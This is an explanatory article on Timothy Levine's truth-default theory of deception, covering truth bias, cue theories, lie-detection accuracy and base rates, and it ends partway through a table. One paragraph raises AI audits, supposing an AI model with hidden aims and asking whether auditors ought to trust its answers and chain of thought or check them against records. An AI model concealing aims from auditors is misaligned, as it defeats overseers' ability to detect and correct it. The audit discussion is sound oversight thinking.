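# Truth-default theory and why lies are caught through context rather than demeanor

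## What does truth-default theory claim?

Truth-default theory describes how people deceive one another and how deception comes to light. Timothy Levine, a professor of communication at the University of Oklahoma, first presented it in 2012, published it as a journal article in 2014 and later gave the full account in a book, *Duped*. The theory's central claim is that people normally believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. It also claims that a liar's manner seldom reveals a lie, and that most lies are discovered afterwards, through evidence or a confession. Earlier theories focused on signs of emotion or mental effort, whereas *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) emphasizes what people say, understood in its context.

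An ordinary lie can introduce the theory's terms. Helen gives her flatmate Mark £90 for her half of the electricity bill, and a few days later she asks whether he has paid it. Mark has spent the money, but he answers that he paid on Monday, from his own account. Helen thanks him and they talk about something else. Five weeks later the supplier sends a reminder that the bill is still unpaid.

### Lies, default belief and truth bias

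Levine defines deception as misleading someone knowingly or on purpose. A lie is a form of deception in which the speaker says something he or she knows to be false and wants the listener to believe it. Mark lied. If he had truthfully answered only that he was on the supplier's website last night, he would have deceived Helen without lying, because she would have drawn the false conclusion herself. If he had sent the money but his bank had rejected the payment without his knowledge, his answer would have been false but honest.

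When Helen thanked Mark, she was in what Levine calls the truth-default, the passive state in which a listener believes a message without considering that it might be deceptive. She never considered whether Mark was being honest, so she made no judgment that his answer was credible. In *When to believe lies*, Levine uses his own readers as an example, since most of them will not have wondered whether he really wrote *Duped* until he raises the question.

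Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest regardless of whether they are. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, credits the term to the communication researchers Steve McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who introduced it in 1986. Researchers measure it as the proportion of messages that a person judges honest. Someone who calls 70 out of 100 messages honest has a truth bias of 0.70, whether 50 or 95 of the 100 were in fact honest. The figure has always been above 0.50 in Levine's own experiments.

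Truth bias is not a direct measure of the truth-default, because researchers have to ask people whether they believe a message, and being asked makes people consider that it might be a lie. A high truth bias therefore shows how people judge messages once they are thinking about honesty, but not whether they would have thought about it without being asked.

### Cues, demeanor, content and context

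When Mark answered, Helen could have paid attention to cues, demeanor or content. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes between these three and treats context as the knowledge a listener needs to use content well.

A cue is a specific behavior that an observer can count or time. Helen could have counted how often Mark looked away or how many details he gave in his answer, or timed the pause before he spoke. Cues can be verbal or nonverbal, and researchers have studied verbal cues such as pronoun choice.

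Demeanor is the overall impression a speaker gives, such as confidence, friendliness or nervousness, through many cues that occur together. In *Cues and Cue Theories*, Levine compares cues to single stars and demeanor to a constellation, since people rarely notice one behavior at a time. He considers demeanor misleading because a substantial number of people give an impression that does not match their honesty. For example, others may find an honest autistic person deceptive and a smooth liar sincere.

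Content is the meaning of what someone says. Levine insists that content is not a cue, because nobody can count a meaning. Mark's answer contained two details, and that number is a cue, while the content is what he said about Monday and his own bank account, which Helen could compare with a bank statement. Levine considers even a count of verifiable details a cue, because it ignores what each detail is. He also distrusts such counts for a personal reason, which is that he has no visual memory and so cannot honestly give a visually detailed description of an event he saw.

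Context covers the situation, the people involved and their habits, their culture, and what they said before and after. Levine gives the example of satire, which readers misunderstand if they do not know its target. He also imagines an article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that the score is poor. A specialist also knows that it is three standard deviations below the average of earlier experiments and that few known mechanisms push people below chance, and so has reason to doubt the result. In Helen's case, suppose that the supplier emails both flatmates whenever it receives a payment. Someone who knows this and hears that Mark paid on Monday will notice that no email came. Content in context is what a message says, understood with knowledge of the situation, the speaker and the known facts. The supplier's reminder is corroborating evidence, which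 is information obtained independently of the speaker's word that confirms or contradicts a claim.

Other researchers draw these lines differently. The psychologists Bella DePaulo and Aldert Vrij, each writing with colleagues, count plausibility as a cue, while Levine treats it as an attribute of content that changes with what the listener knows. He also notes that four of the five strongest indicators of lying in DePaulo's 2003 review were demeanors by his definition, and that only the number of details was a cue. So his advice to ignore cues is narrower than it sounds, and a researcher with a broader definition could accept much of it while still recommending some "cues". The disagreement is partly about words, but the distinction matters in practice, because judging whether the details in Mark's answer fit requires knowing the household, whereas counting them does not.

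### The theories Levine was answering

In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) groups most rival theories as "cue theories". He says they all rest on the same argument, that lying and telling the truth put people in different psychological states, which produce specific, observable behaviors. On this view, an observer who knows the behaviors can detect lies indirectly, with some chance of error.

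The theories differ over which psychological state matters. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that liars feel anxiety, fear or even delight, and cannot fully suppress these emotions. *Reading Lies*, by Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, describes how, under this "leakage" hypothesis, the emotion shows in the face, hands and arms, or legs and feet. An observer who accepted the hypothesis might expect Mark to fidget or avoid Helen's eyes.

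Vrij's own approach starts from the mental effort of lying. Mark has to invent a payment, make it sound real, and avoid any detail that Helen could contradict. He also has reason to worry about whether she believes him, while a person who had paid would probably assume she did and only have to remember the payment. The extra work might lead to longer pauses or a less detailed story. Interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon published in 1996, adds that liars watch their listeners and adjust their behavior to the reactions they get. An observer therefore sees a mix of deliberate behavior and behavior the liar fails to control.

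Vrij and colleagues object to the emotional version of cue theory because a truth teller in the same situation may feel the same emotions as a liar. This objection is hard to answer, since an innocent suspect in a police interview has good reason to be afraid. Vrij and colleagues are also cautious about mental effort. They write that lying may not produce clear cues by itself, and that interviewers seem to need specific techniques to bring out the differences. Vrij is therefore closer to Levine than the label "cue theory" suggests, at least on what an observer can learn by simply watching.

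Levine also objects to how supporters of these theories explain failed predictions. If liars and truth tellers behave alike in an experiment, a follower of Ekman can reply that too little was at stake for the liars to feel anything, and a follower of Buller and Burgoon can reply that the conversation was too short. Levine calls this circular, because the missing difference is then the only evidence that the stakes were low. The objection applies to explanations that researchers supply afterwards, but not to a researcher who fixes the stakes in advance and accepts the result either way. The theories therefore have to be judged by the experiments, where most of the behavioral differences have been small.

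Levine's alternative begins with the claim that liars and truth tellers have the same aims. Both want ordinary things, such as money, approval or a quiet evening, and people lie when the truth would get in the way. Mark wanted to avoid a quarrel with Helen, and if he had paid the bill, he could have avoided it by telling the truth. DePaulo had already argued in 1992 that liars and truth tellers both try to appear truthful, and in similar ways. If that is right, there is less reason to expect liars to behave distinctively.

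### Where the theory came from

The idea began with an experiment that Levine ran with McCornack while a graduate student, published in 1990. McCornack wondered whether warning people about possible deception would counteract truth bias. The warning reduced the bias, but even participants made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he at first blamed this tendency on flawed or lazy thinking and saw it as the direct cause of people's poor ability to catch lies. He gradually came to think that it is useful and usually leads to correct conclusions. He had meant to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory", but a colleague, Torsten Reimer, suggested "default", which describes the idea better and does not sound like a fault.

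Levine drew on Daniel Gilbert's work on the psychology of belief, which revived an idea of the philosopher Spinoza. In Gilbert's model, people accept a statement for the moment as part of understanding it, rather than understanding it first and then deciding whether to accept it. Rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort, and a distracted person may never get to it.

The philosopher of language Paul Grice argued that people interpret each other on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, which includes not saying what he or she believes to be false. This lets listeners understand more than the speaker says. If Mark says that he was on the supplier's website last night, Helen takes him to mean that he paid, since the remark would otherwise be a strange answer to her question. Conversation would be very slow without such inferences, and deceivers exploit them.

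Levine also credits the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who showed that simple rules of thumb can work well in environments that suit them, and the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people manage the impressions they make. Some parts of the theory could be right even if others are wrong. One could, for example, accept Grice's account of conversation and still doubt that belief is as automatic as Gilbert supposed.

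### From belief to judgment

The theory describes a sequence that starts with default belief. Helen hears Mark's answer and believes it. If nothing disturbs her belief, the sequence stops there. Levine (2021) explains in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people in this state believe honest and deceptive messages alike, so they are right about the truths but fooled by the lies.

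To leave the truth-default, a listener needs a trigger, an event or piece of information that makes him or her consider deception. Levine lists five kinds, without claiming that the list is complete:

- a motive to lie, as when Helen learns that Mark is badly in debt;
- a dishonest demeanor, as when Mark seems nervous or evasive;
- an incoherent message, as when Mark says that he paid on Monday and then that he is waiting for his wages before he pays;
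- a conflict with known facts, such as the supplier's reminder;
- a warning from a third party, perhaps a former flatmate who lost money to Mark.

A researcher's request to rate someone's honesty is also a trigger, and Levine thinks this is why laboratory tasks differ so much from ordinary conversation.

A weak trigger may have no effect, but a strong enough one makes a person suspicious, though not yet convinced of a lie. Helen might think at first that Mark's payment and the supplier's letter had crossed in the post. Once suspicious, she looks for evidence by going back over what Mark told her, asking to see his bank statement, or telephoning the supplier. She judges that he lied if she finds enough evidence; otherwise, she may stay suspicious or go back to believing him. The trigger can come weeks after the lie, as it did here, and the same letter can both raise the doubt and help settle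 it.

Levine includes a dishonest demeanor in his list of triggers because it makes people suspicious, although he thinks it is a poor guide to whether someone is lying. Nervous honest people therefore attract undeserved suspicion, and confident liars avoid it.

The theory is also weak here because Levine does not quantify the thresholds that a trigger or a body of evidence must cross. When a listener does not become suspicious, a defender of the theory can always say that the trigger was too weak, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning Levine criticizes in cue theories. The solution, as for cue theories, is to specify the trigger before the experiment and predict its effect.

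Levine (2022) later extended the theory to political falsehoods that people accept even though they are implausible and can be disproved. He proposed that three factors together affect how likely a listener is to accept a claim: whether it fits the listener's beliefs, whether it fits the beliefs of people around the listener, and how often the listener has heard it.

In the 2014 article, Levine set out the theory as 14 propositions, though he gives the number as 12 on his website. In several of them, he claims that most people are honest most of the time and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. In others, he claims that listeners detect lies best when the liar confesses or when they can compare what the speaker said with outside evidence or what they already know. Well-chosen questions can help produce both confessions and checkable content, while badly chosen ones can make judgments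 worse.

### Why believing people usually pays

Levine calls the truth-default adaptive, meaning that people are better off with it than without it. One of his reasons is that communication depends on it. He argues that if nobody could presume honesty, people would have to verify all the information they received, and they would have little time or confidence left for learning from one another or working together.

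The rest of the case depends on the base rate, which is the share of messages in a given setting that are lies. Suppose 5 in every 100 statements are lies. A listener who believes all of them will be right 95 times without any effort. Investigating each statement might catch some of the five lies, but the listener would spend most of the effort on honest people and would probably accuse some of them of lying.

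Levine argues that trust is an advantage only where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm. Suspicion becomes useful where deception is common or its consequences are serious. A low rate of lying is therefore not enough to make trust an advantage. Five false answers about household bills are a nuisance, but a single false answer from a company's accountant could ruin the company.

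Believing people is useful, but theories differ on how the mind comes to do it. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. According to that account, listeners weigh the information they have by how diagnostic it seems, and they reach belief and disbelief by the same process. Helen might then have believed Mark because she had nothing else to go on and relied on her experience that people usually tell the truth. According to Levine, she believed him because it did not occur to her to doubt him. The two theories make many of the same predictions about behavior, so the fact that people believe a great deal does not show which is right.

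The choice between judging a speaker and checking a claim also arises in an AI audit, an investigation of whether an AI model has hidden or unintended behaviors or aims. Auditors can question the model and judge its answers. They can also read the transcript, the stored record of the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. The transcript may include a chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before or between actions, but the model produces that text too. Should auditors rely on questioning models, or on checking what models write against records and experiments?

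## Do people really believe others by default?

Truth bias and the truth-default are easy to confuse. If Helen had wondered whether Mark was lying about the bill and decided he was not, she would have shown truth bias, but she would have left the truth-default as soon as she wondered. Researchers have strong evidence for truth bias, at least when people must choose between "honest" and "lying". They have less evidence that deception seldom comes to mind, and they disagree about whether belief is automatic.

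### Truth bias after a warning

In a 1990 experiment with couples, McCornack and Levine warned some participants that their partner might lie. These participants still leaned towards believing their partner, and Levine and Rachel Kim replicated the result in 2011.

Couples have good reasons to trust each other, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people lean towards belief by default. But Levine describes the same pattern across hundreds of experiments in which people tried to tell honest messages from lies. Participants believed more often than they doubted, even when researchers had told them to expect some deception. Usually about half of the messages were lies, so participants believed too many of them.

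### How often does deception come to mind?

To test the truth-default, researchers have to find out what people are thinking before anyone asks them about honesty. Levine and his doctoral student David Clare did this by having participants list their thoughts. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, describes two such experiments. In the first, 72 people watched recorded interviews of people talking about their own lives. Participants who listed their thoughts before judging whether the answers were honest mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the answers, compared with 23.93% for those who made the judgments first. In the second, 68 people interviewed a research assistant face-to-face and reported their thoughts aloud. The figures were under 1% when participants had not first been asked about honesty and 8.46% when they had.

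These percentages probably understate how often people think about honesty. Participants who had just judged an answer must have considered whether it was honest, yet in the first experiment they mentioned honesty for fewer than a quarter of the answers. If the method missed the same proportion of such thoughts among the unprompted participants, they would have considered honesty for about 18% of the answers. Even by this rough estimate, they left most answers unquestioned, as Levine's theory predicts.

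A third experiment, which Clare ran for his dissertation, gave a less clear result. He showed 186 students a ten-minute job interview with another student and asked them to list their thoughts. He told about a third of them to watch for lies, and about half filled in a questionnaire about honesty first. Across all the groups, 59.1% mentioned honesty at least once. Clare noticed that as many students commented on the interviewee's neckline as on her honesty. The average student listed about seven relevant thoughts. Students who got neither the warning nor the questionnaire averaged 0.42 thoughts about honesty, compared with 1.54 for those who got both.

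The questionnaire answers are harder to reconcile with the truth-default. Students rated how far they agreed that they had considered the interviewee's honesty, and even those who had not been told to watch for lies averaged 5.26 out of 7. They may have had doubts that they didn't write down, or the questions may have led them to "remember" doubts they never had. A job interview is also an awkward setting for studying unprompted belief, because applicants have an obvious motive to exaggerate, and a motive is one of Levine's triggers for suspicion.

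Clare expected students to think more about honesty when the outcome mattered to them. He told some that the interviewee wanted a seat on a board that advised the university on student matters, and others that she wanted a research assistant job. The difference had no reliable effect. He concluded that researchers still did not know what, apart from direct questions and instructions, makes people start to consider deception.

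Levine gives the example of psychology studies, in which research assistants often pose as ordinary participants. He says the real participants almost never suspect them. He gives no counts, but the practice would hardly have lasted if participants routinely wondered who was genuine.

### How often do people lie?

Levine's argument that trust is useful depends on lies being uncommon. In an online survey reported in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The researchers defined a lie broadly, as any intentional attempt to mislead someone. They asked separately about lies to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, and about lies told face-to-face or by other means.

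The average was 1.65 lies, in line with the one or two a day that DePaulo and colleagues found in diary studies in 1996. But the average is misleading, because almost 60% of the respondents reported no lies. Just 5.3% told half the lies, and the most prolific 1% told more than a fifth.

These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have forgotten or concealed their lies. However, Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere found that such reports correlated with other measures of lying, according to Serota and Levine (2014), who found a similar group of prolific liars in the United Kingdom. A survey of a single day also cannot distinguish a habitual liar from someone who lied unusually often that day. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan therefore had about 630 people record their lies daily for three months. According to HealthDay's *Liar Liar Chronic Fibbers Are Rare Study Reveals*, three-quarters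 of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. The number of lies people told varied from day to day, but many of the lies came from the same few participants.

The 2010 survey by Serota and colleagues counted lies but not conversations, so it can't establish the base rate of lying that the argument for trust depends on. It still supports Levine's premise, because one or two lies would be a small share of what most people say in a day. The uneven distribution of lies also matters to individual listeners. If Mark is one of the few prolific liars, Helen hears far more lies than the average suggests, and believing him by default is a worse policy for her than for most people.

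### Is belief automatic?

Gilbert's model, in which people accept a statement as part of understanding it, would explain why they believe others so easily. *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) describes the experiments behind it. In 1990, Gilbert and colleagues showed participants videos of smiles and told them after each one whether it was genuine or fake. On some trials, participants also had to respond to a tone. When later asked which smiles were genuine, they were more likely to call a smile genuine if the tone had distracted them. Gilbert proposed that people first accept every smile as genuine, and that the distraction kept them from correcting this when the smile was fake.

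Gilbert's group also found that warning people about false information did not stop them from initially believing it. In 1993 they reported that people leaned towards belief under time pressure, and less so when they had more time. Both results are consistent with people believing a claim first and checking it afterwards.

Other psychologists have found that people can disbelieve a statement just as quickly. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann showed in 2009 that people with relevant background knowledge can reject a false statement rapidly and with little effort. For example, if Helen had known that the supplier's payment system was down all Monday, she could have rejected Mark's answer as soon as she heard it. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggested in 2013 that Gilbert's effect appears only when people know nothing about the subject and the statements contain little information.

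Street and Kingstone suspected that Gilbert's distracted participants had been guessing. They adapted his procedure for 82 students, using silent eight-second clips of people speaking. After each clip, the word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared on the screen, and on some trials a tone interrupted the students while they read it. The students later had to remember which word had followed each speaker. About half had to answer "truth" or "lie", and they chose "truth" for 56% of the interrupted clips but only 47% of the others. The rest could also answer "unsure". When they gave a definite answer, they chose "truth" for 51% of the interrupted clips and 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

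If the students had automatically believed every speaker, the extra option should not have mattered. A defender of Gilbert could reply that someone may press "unsure" while still believing unconsciously. Street and Kingstone answer that Gilbert's evidence also consists of deliberate responses, so this reply would undermine his experiments too. But their experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests, because the students were recalling a label, not deciding whether to trust someone. The result weakens Gilbert's evidence but does not show how people come to believe each other in conversation.

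Levine could give up Gilbert's claim that the mind accepts each statement before checking it and still keep most of his own theory, because people might fail to think of deception either way. But Levine has also written that "the human unconscious is a believer" and that doubt requires effort. The experiments on fast disbelief count against that stronger view.

### Belief as an informed guess

Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account explains truth bias without assuming that people believe others by default. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) separates information about a particular statement, such as a confession that it is false, from general information, such as the knowledge that salespeople often lie or that a certain friend rarely does. The less people can learn from the statement itself, the more they rely on what they know in general. Since most people are honest most of the time, this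 usually leads them to guess that a speaker is honest. Street cites experiments in which children as young as four also used good evidence when they had it, instead of believing or disbelieving everything.

Street's account differs most clearly from Levine's when people expect lies. Street predicts that they will lean towards disbelief from the start, and that this takes no more effort than belief. He cites a 1997 experiment by Millar and Millar, in which suspicious participants judged about as many messages to be lies when distracted by a second task as when they were not. If doubting took more effort than believing, the second task should have made them doubt less. Levine also expects people to judge less accurately as lies become more common, while Street expects them to judge more accurately if they anticipate lies and have no good cues.

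Levine can reply that expecting lies is itself a trigger, so suspicious participants had left the truth-default before they judged anything. That is a fair reading of his theory, but as Street complains, it makes the theory harder to test, because almost anything that leads to disbelief can be called a trigger after the fact.

The "unsure" option also separates guessing from belief. Street and Daniel Richardson had people judge speakers continuously from the moment a clip began. Participants who had to choose between truth and lie leaned towards truth early on, but this bias disappeared when they could say they were unsure. This also qualifies the evidence for truth bias, because most experiments offer only two answers and some of the belief they record may be guessing.

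Some findings are hard for Street's account to explain too. In a 2013 experiment, Charles Bond and colleagues told participants about the speakers' incentives, which perfectly indicated who was lying, and the participants were almost always right. When they could also see how the speakers behaved, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. People who adapted well to the available information would have ignored the behavior. Street acknowledges that his account does not explain how people weigh one piece of specific evidence against another. It also does not explain how they combine different kinds of general knowledge, which matters because suspicion often reduces truth bias without reversing it.

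General knowledge can also be wrong. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes experiments in which people could cheat for money. Across 31 comparisons, participants' estimates of how many others would be dishonest were too high by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Street claims only that people guess sensibly from what they believe, so these errors do not refute him. But if people also overestimate lying in ordinary conversation, he has to explain why they believe each other as much as they do.

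Levine accepts that people can remain truth-biased after they leave the truth-default. Street could therefore be right about how people judge honesty when they think about it, even if Levine is right that they seldom do. Clare's thought-listing experiments are the most direct support for Levine's claim, but they are small, and Levine supervised Clare's doctoral work.

### Investigators who expect guilt

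Police investigators are a well-known exception to truth bias. In 2002, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin found that experienced detectives were more likely than students to mistake suspects' honest denials for lies. Detectives may expect people to lie, or they may expect suspects to be guilty, which would make their denials lies. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick used confessions to separate these explanations in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (2005). Investigators should doubt a confession if they expect lies, but believe it if they expect guilt.

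In one study, researchers recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. They played ten of the confessions, half of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students. The investigators judged 65.4% of the confessions true, compared with 54.6% for the students, and were more confident in their judgments. Both groups believed the true confessions about equally often, but the investigators believed 67% of the false ones and the students 46%. The investigators were therefore biased towards guilt, which made them more trusting than the students when the speaker was confessing.

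In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told a new group of 20 investigators and 21 students that exactly half of the confessions were false. This time the investigators judged 51.5% of the confessions true and the students 49.5%. The groups were small, but the result fits Street's account well, because a single sentence about the setting removed the difference between investigators and students. The investigators were still no better than chance at telling true confessions from false ones.

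It is less certain why investigators presume guilt. In the first experiment, those with special training in interviewing or detecting deception leaned further towards guilt, as did those with more years of service. Training and experience may have taught them to presume guilt, but the correlation cannot rule out other explanations. Most confessions that police hear may well be true, and if so, the presumption would be correct more often at work than in an experiment where half the confessions were false.

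Listeners may also trust some speakers less than others. In *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*, Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024) found that most people in a sample of 116,914 felt trusted, but men, members of US minorities, and people with less education or income were less likely to. The data measure how trusted people feel, not whether others believe them, but they are a reason to doubt that everyone benefits equally from a truth-default.

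### Does distrust help?

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) argues that making people less trusting can make them worse at detecting lies. In the study, 93 students watched eight videos of people denying that they had stolen $100, some of whom were lying. One group squinted while watching, to create distrust without mentioning it. A second group opened their eyes wide, which was meant to create trust. The students then rated how deceptive each speaker was on a seven-point scale.

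The squinting students rated truth-tellers as more deceptive than liars, with averages of 4.15 and 3.27, while the wide-eyed students rated liars as more deceptive, by 4.22 to 3.27. In a second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent clip, and those who squinted again rated truth-tellers as more deceptive, by 5.31 to 3.19. Stel and colleagues proposed that distrust makes people think deliberately, and so rely more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave, such as the belief that they avoid eye contact.

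Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognizing honest messages, but he rejects this explanation. Most of these cues are unrelated to lying, so a judge who relies on them should perform at about chance, not far below it. He also notes that suspicious people in earlier experiments caught more lies but doubted more truths, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks results as extreme as Stel's would require unusual speakers, such as nervous truth-tellers and smooth liars.

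Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, reply that research on suspicion may not apply to distrust, because a suspicious person is uncertain about someone's motives while a distrustful person already expects the worst. They add that more than a quarter of the students in the second experiment mentioned hand movements, a cue that can make judgments less accurate because people often take movement as a sign of lying, although liars tend to move their hands less. They also point out that mistaken beliefs explained only part of the effect in their own analysis.

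Levine's objection to the explanation is convincing, because one misleading cue that a minority mentioned could hardly have reversed the judgments so completely. Unusual speakers cannot fully explain the reversal either, since both groups in the first experiment watched the same eight videos and only the squinting students judged them backwards. The second experiment had about nine students for each combination of eye instruction and honest or lying speaker, and only four clips. The work is weak evidence that distrust makes people mistake truth-tellers for liars and vice versa, until someone repeats it with many more speakers.

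Researchers more often find that suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more truths. That alone makes general distrust a poor remedy, because where most messages are honest, it would produce many more false accusations than discovered lies.

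## Why do a speaker's manner and behavior reveal so little?

Suspicion would do less harm if people could tell who was lying. When Helen asked Mark about the electricity bill, she could have caught his lie from his manner only if something showed that he wasn't just tired or distracted. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether such signs exist and whether listeners notice them. Listeners distinguish lies from truth only slightly better than chance, mainly because liars and honest people behave so similarly.

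### How accurate are people?

The best-known evidence comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 206 earlier reports. In these, 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths. The judges had no special training, used no aids such as a polygraph, and decided on the spot. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 speakers, who talked for just under a minute.

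The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 61% of the truths correctly but only 47% of the lies. Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steve McCornack had called this difference the "veracity effect" in 1999. Truth bias explains it, since people who judge most messages honest will get more of the truths right than the lies.

Accuracy varied little between experiments. Of the 292 groups that had to choose between "truth" and "lie", fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%, and the best averaged 73%. The extreme averages came from small experiments, which suggests that most of them were due to luck. In experiments where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to doubt more of the truths, so the judges differed much more in suspicion than in perceptiveness.

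Bond and DePaulo think the ability is not negligible. Measured against the differences between judges, people's advantage over guessing is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. So people can detect some lies, but Helen would still misjudge nearly half of what she heard in such an experiment.

Watching a speaker does little to help people detect lies. Judges who had only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had only sound and 54% for those who had both. When experimenters compared the formats directly, people did better with a written transcript than with silent video, and about as well with a transcript as with both sound and picture. The little that people can detect therefore seems to come mostly from the speaker's words.

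A few circumstances improve accuracy slightly, but not enough to make demeanor a good basis for accusing anyone. Judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those with none, and unprepared lies were slightly easier to spot than prepared ones.

### How weak are the cues?

The judges may have been looking for the wrong cues, or there may have been few useful cues to find. In *Cues to deception*, DePaulo and colleagues (2003) addressed the second possibility by combining 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth tellers. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, told less compelling stories, and included fewer of the small imperfections that are normal in honest accounts. However, many of the cues had little or no connection with lying.

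*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median difference of 0.10 standard deviations between liars and truth tellers across 88 behavioral cues. At that size, the behavior of the two groups overlaps by 96%. If measurements of such a cue follow a bell curve, an observer who compares one liar with one truth teller will pick out the liar about 53% of the time, even when the observer measures the cue perfectly and knows which way it points.

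People around the world also mistakenly expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo suggest that this stereotype comes from a double standard. People excuse their own lies as small and practical, but imagine that other liars feel guilty and afraid of being caught. Since most liars don't feel this way, they don't look like the stereotype, and people believe them.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, examined whether people detect lies poorly because they have mistaken beliefs about the cues or because the cues are weak. In one of four meta-analyses, they examined which of 66 behaviors go with being judged a liar. Speakers who seemed incompetent were especially likely to be disbelieved, with a correlation of 0.59. Hartwig and Bond also examined which behaviors go with actually lying, and how closely the two patterns match. They concluded that weak cues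 limit accuracy more than mistaken beliefs do. If they are right, teaching people the correct cues can't help much, because even those cues are only weakly related to lying.

Even the small average differences reported between liars and truth-tellers may be overestimates. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke used computer simulations to examine how the published results might have arisen. Many experiments on cues are small, so chance can produce a large difference in either direction, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a difference. The average of the published results will then be too large. Luke argues that this could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects, especially for cues that only a few studies have measured.

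Levine also complains that researchers who combine several cues into a formula often fit it closely to one set of speakers and don't test it on another. The formula can then seem accurate because it reflects chance patterns in that sample.

### Transparent liars and misleading demeanor

Although cues are weak, people still detect lies slightly better than chance, and by about the same margin in study after study. Levine's explanation is that a few people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while for most people, how honest they seem has nothing to do with whether they are honest.

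Under the first explanation, only about one liar in eight would have to be transparent to produce Bond and DePaulo's averages. Suppose listeners can't tell most lies from truths and judge 61% of both to be honest. They will be right about 61% of the truths and catch 39% of the ordinary lies. If they also catch every transparent liar, then about 13% of the lies must come from transparent liars for listeners to catch 47% of all lies.

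These averages don't prove that Levine is right, because they could also arise if every liar gave off a faint signal. In that case, a more attentive observer might get better at judging every speaker. But if only a few liars give themselves away clearly, as Levine proposes, paying closer attention will make little difference with the rest.

Levine's second reason is that some people come across as honest while others attract doubt. He and his colleagues traced this difference to 11 behaviors and impressions that work together. In a 2011 paper, they chose speakers whose demeanor either matched or contradicted their honesty, and this choice explained as much as 98% of the variation in judges' accuracy in one experiment. Judges did well when the liars seemed shifty and the truth tellers sincere, and badly when the reverse was true.

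The experiments show that listeners rely heavily on demeanor and that it can mislead them. Because the researchers deliberately selected the speakers, the 98% figure doesn't measure how often demeanor and honesty conflict in ordinary life. But if demeanor usually matched honesty, judges in other experiments would score far above 54%. When a group includes many speakers whose demeanor matches their honesty and many whose demeanor doesn't, judges' successes with the first kind and mistakes with the second largely cancel out.

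This also explains why experience with one person can mislead. If Mark seems relaxed and open whenever he speaks, Helen may conclude that he is honest, though she has only learned his usual manner. A change in his manner that occurred only when he lied would help her, but she could discover it only by learning afterwards which of his statements were false.

### Why accuracy depends on how many people lie

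In Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 of the 384 groups of judges heard equal numbers of truths and lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes their data with this in mind. An even split makes guessing easy to define, but it hides how people would do where lies are rare. Park and Levine published a formula in 2001 that corrects for this:

accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

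With Bond and DePaulo's figures and an even split of truths and lies, the formula gives (0.61 × 0.5) + (0.47 × 0.5), or 54%. Accuracy would rise from 47% if every message were a lie to 61% if every message were true, increasing by 1.4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of truths.

The formula is arithmetic, so it must hold if the two accuracy figures stay the same when the proportion of lies changes. Experiments can test whether they do. People might notice that they are hearing more lies and become more suspicious, which would raise their accuracy on lies and lower it on truths. In 2006, Levine, Rachel Kim, Park and Mikayla Hughes varied the proportion of lies that participants judged and found that overall accuracy changed in a straight line, as the formula predicts. Levine and other colleagues extended the work to live interaction in 2014.

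Bond and DePaulo question whether the formula applies outside the laboratory, where people often have some idea of how common lying is in a setting and may adjust their suspicion to it. Liars can also choose settings where people are trusting. Kassin's experiments with confessions also suggest that knowing the base rate changes people's judgments, so a person's two accuracy figures are not fixed. The formula works best where listeners don't know the base rate or don't respond to it.

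#### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a company asks its employees about 10,000 expense claims, and 500 of the answers (5%) are lies. A manager judges every answer on the spot, with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found. The manager catches 235 of the lies (47%) but also disbelieves 3,705 of the 9,500 honest answers (39%). About 6% of the 3,940 answers the manager disbelieves are lies.

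Now suppose the company compares each claim with card payments and suppliers' invoices instead. These records are incomplete, so assume the check catches only 60% of the lies. Clerical errors also make it flag 1% of the honest answers. These two figures are invented, but the results show why a low false-alarm rate matters so much.

| Method | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
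|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | 0 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | no flags | 95% |
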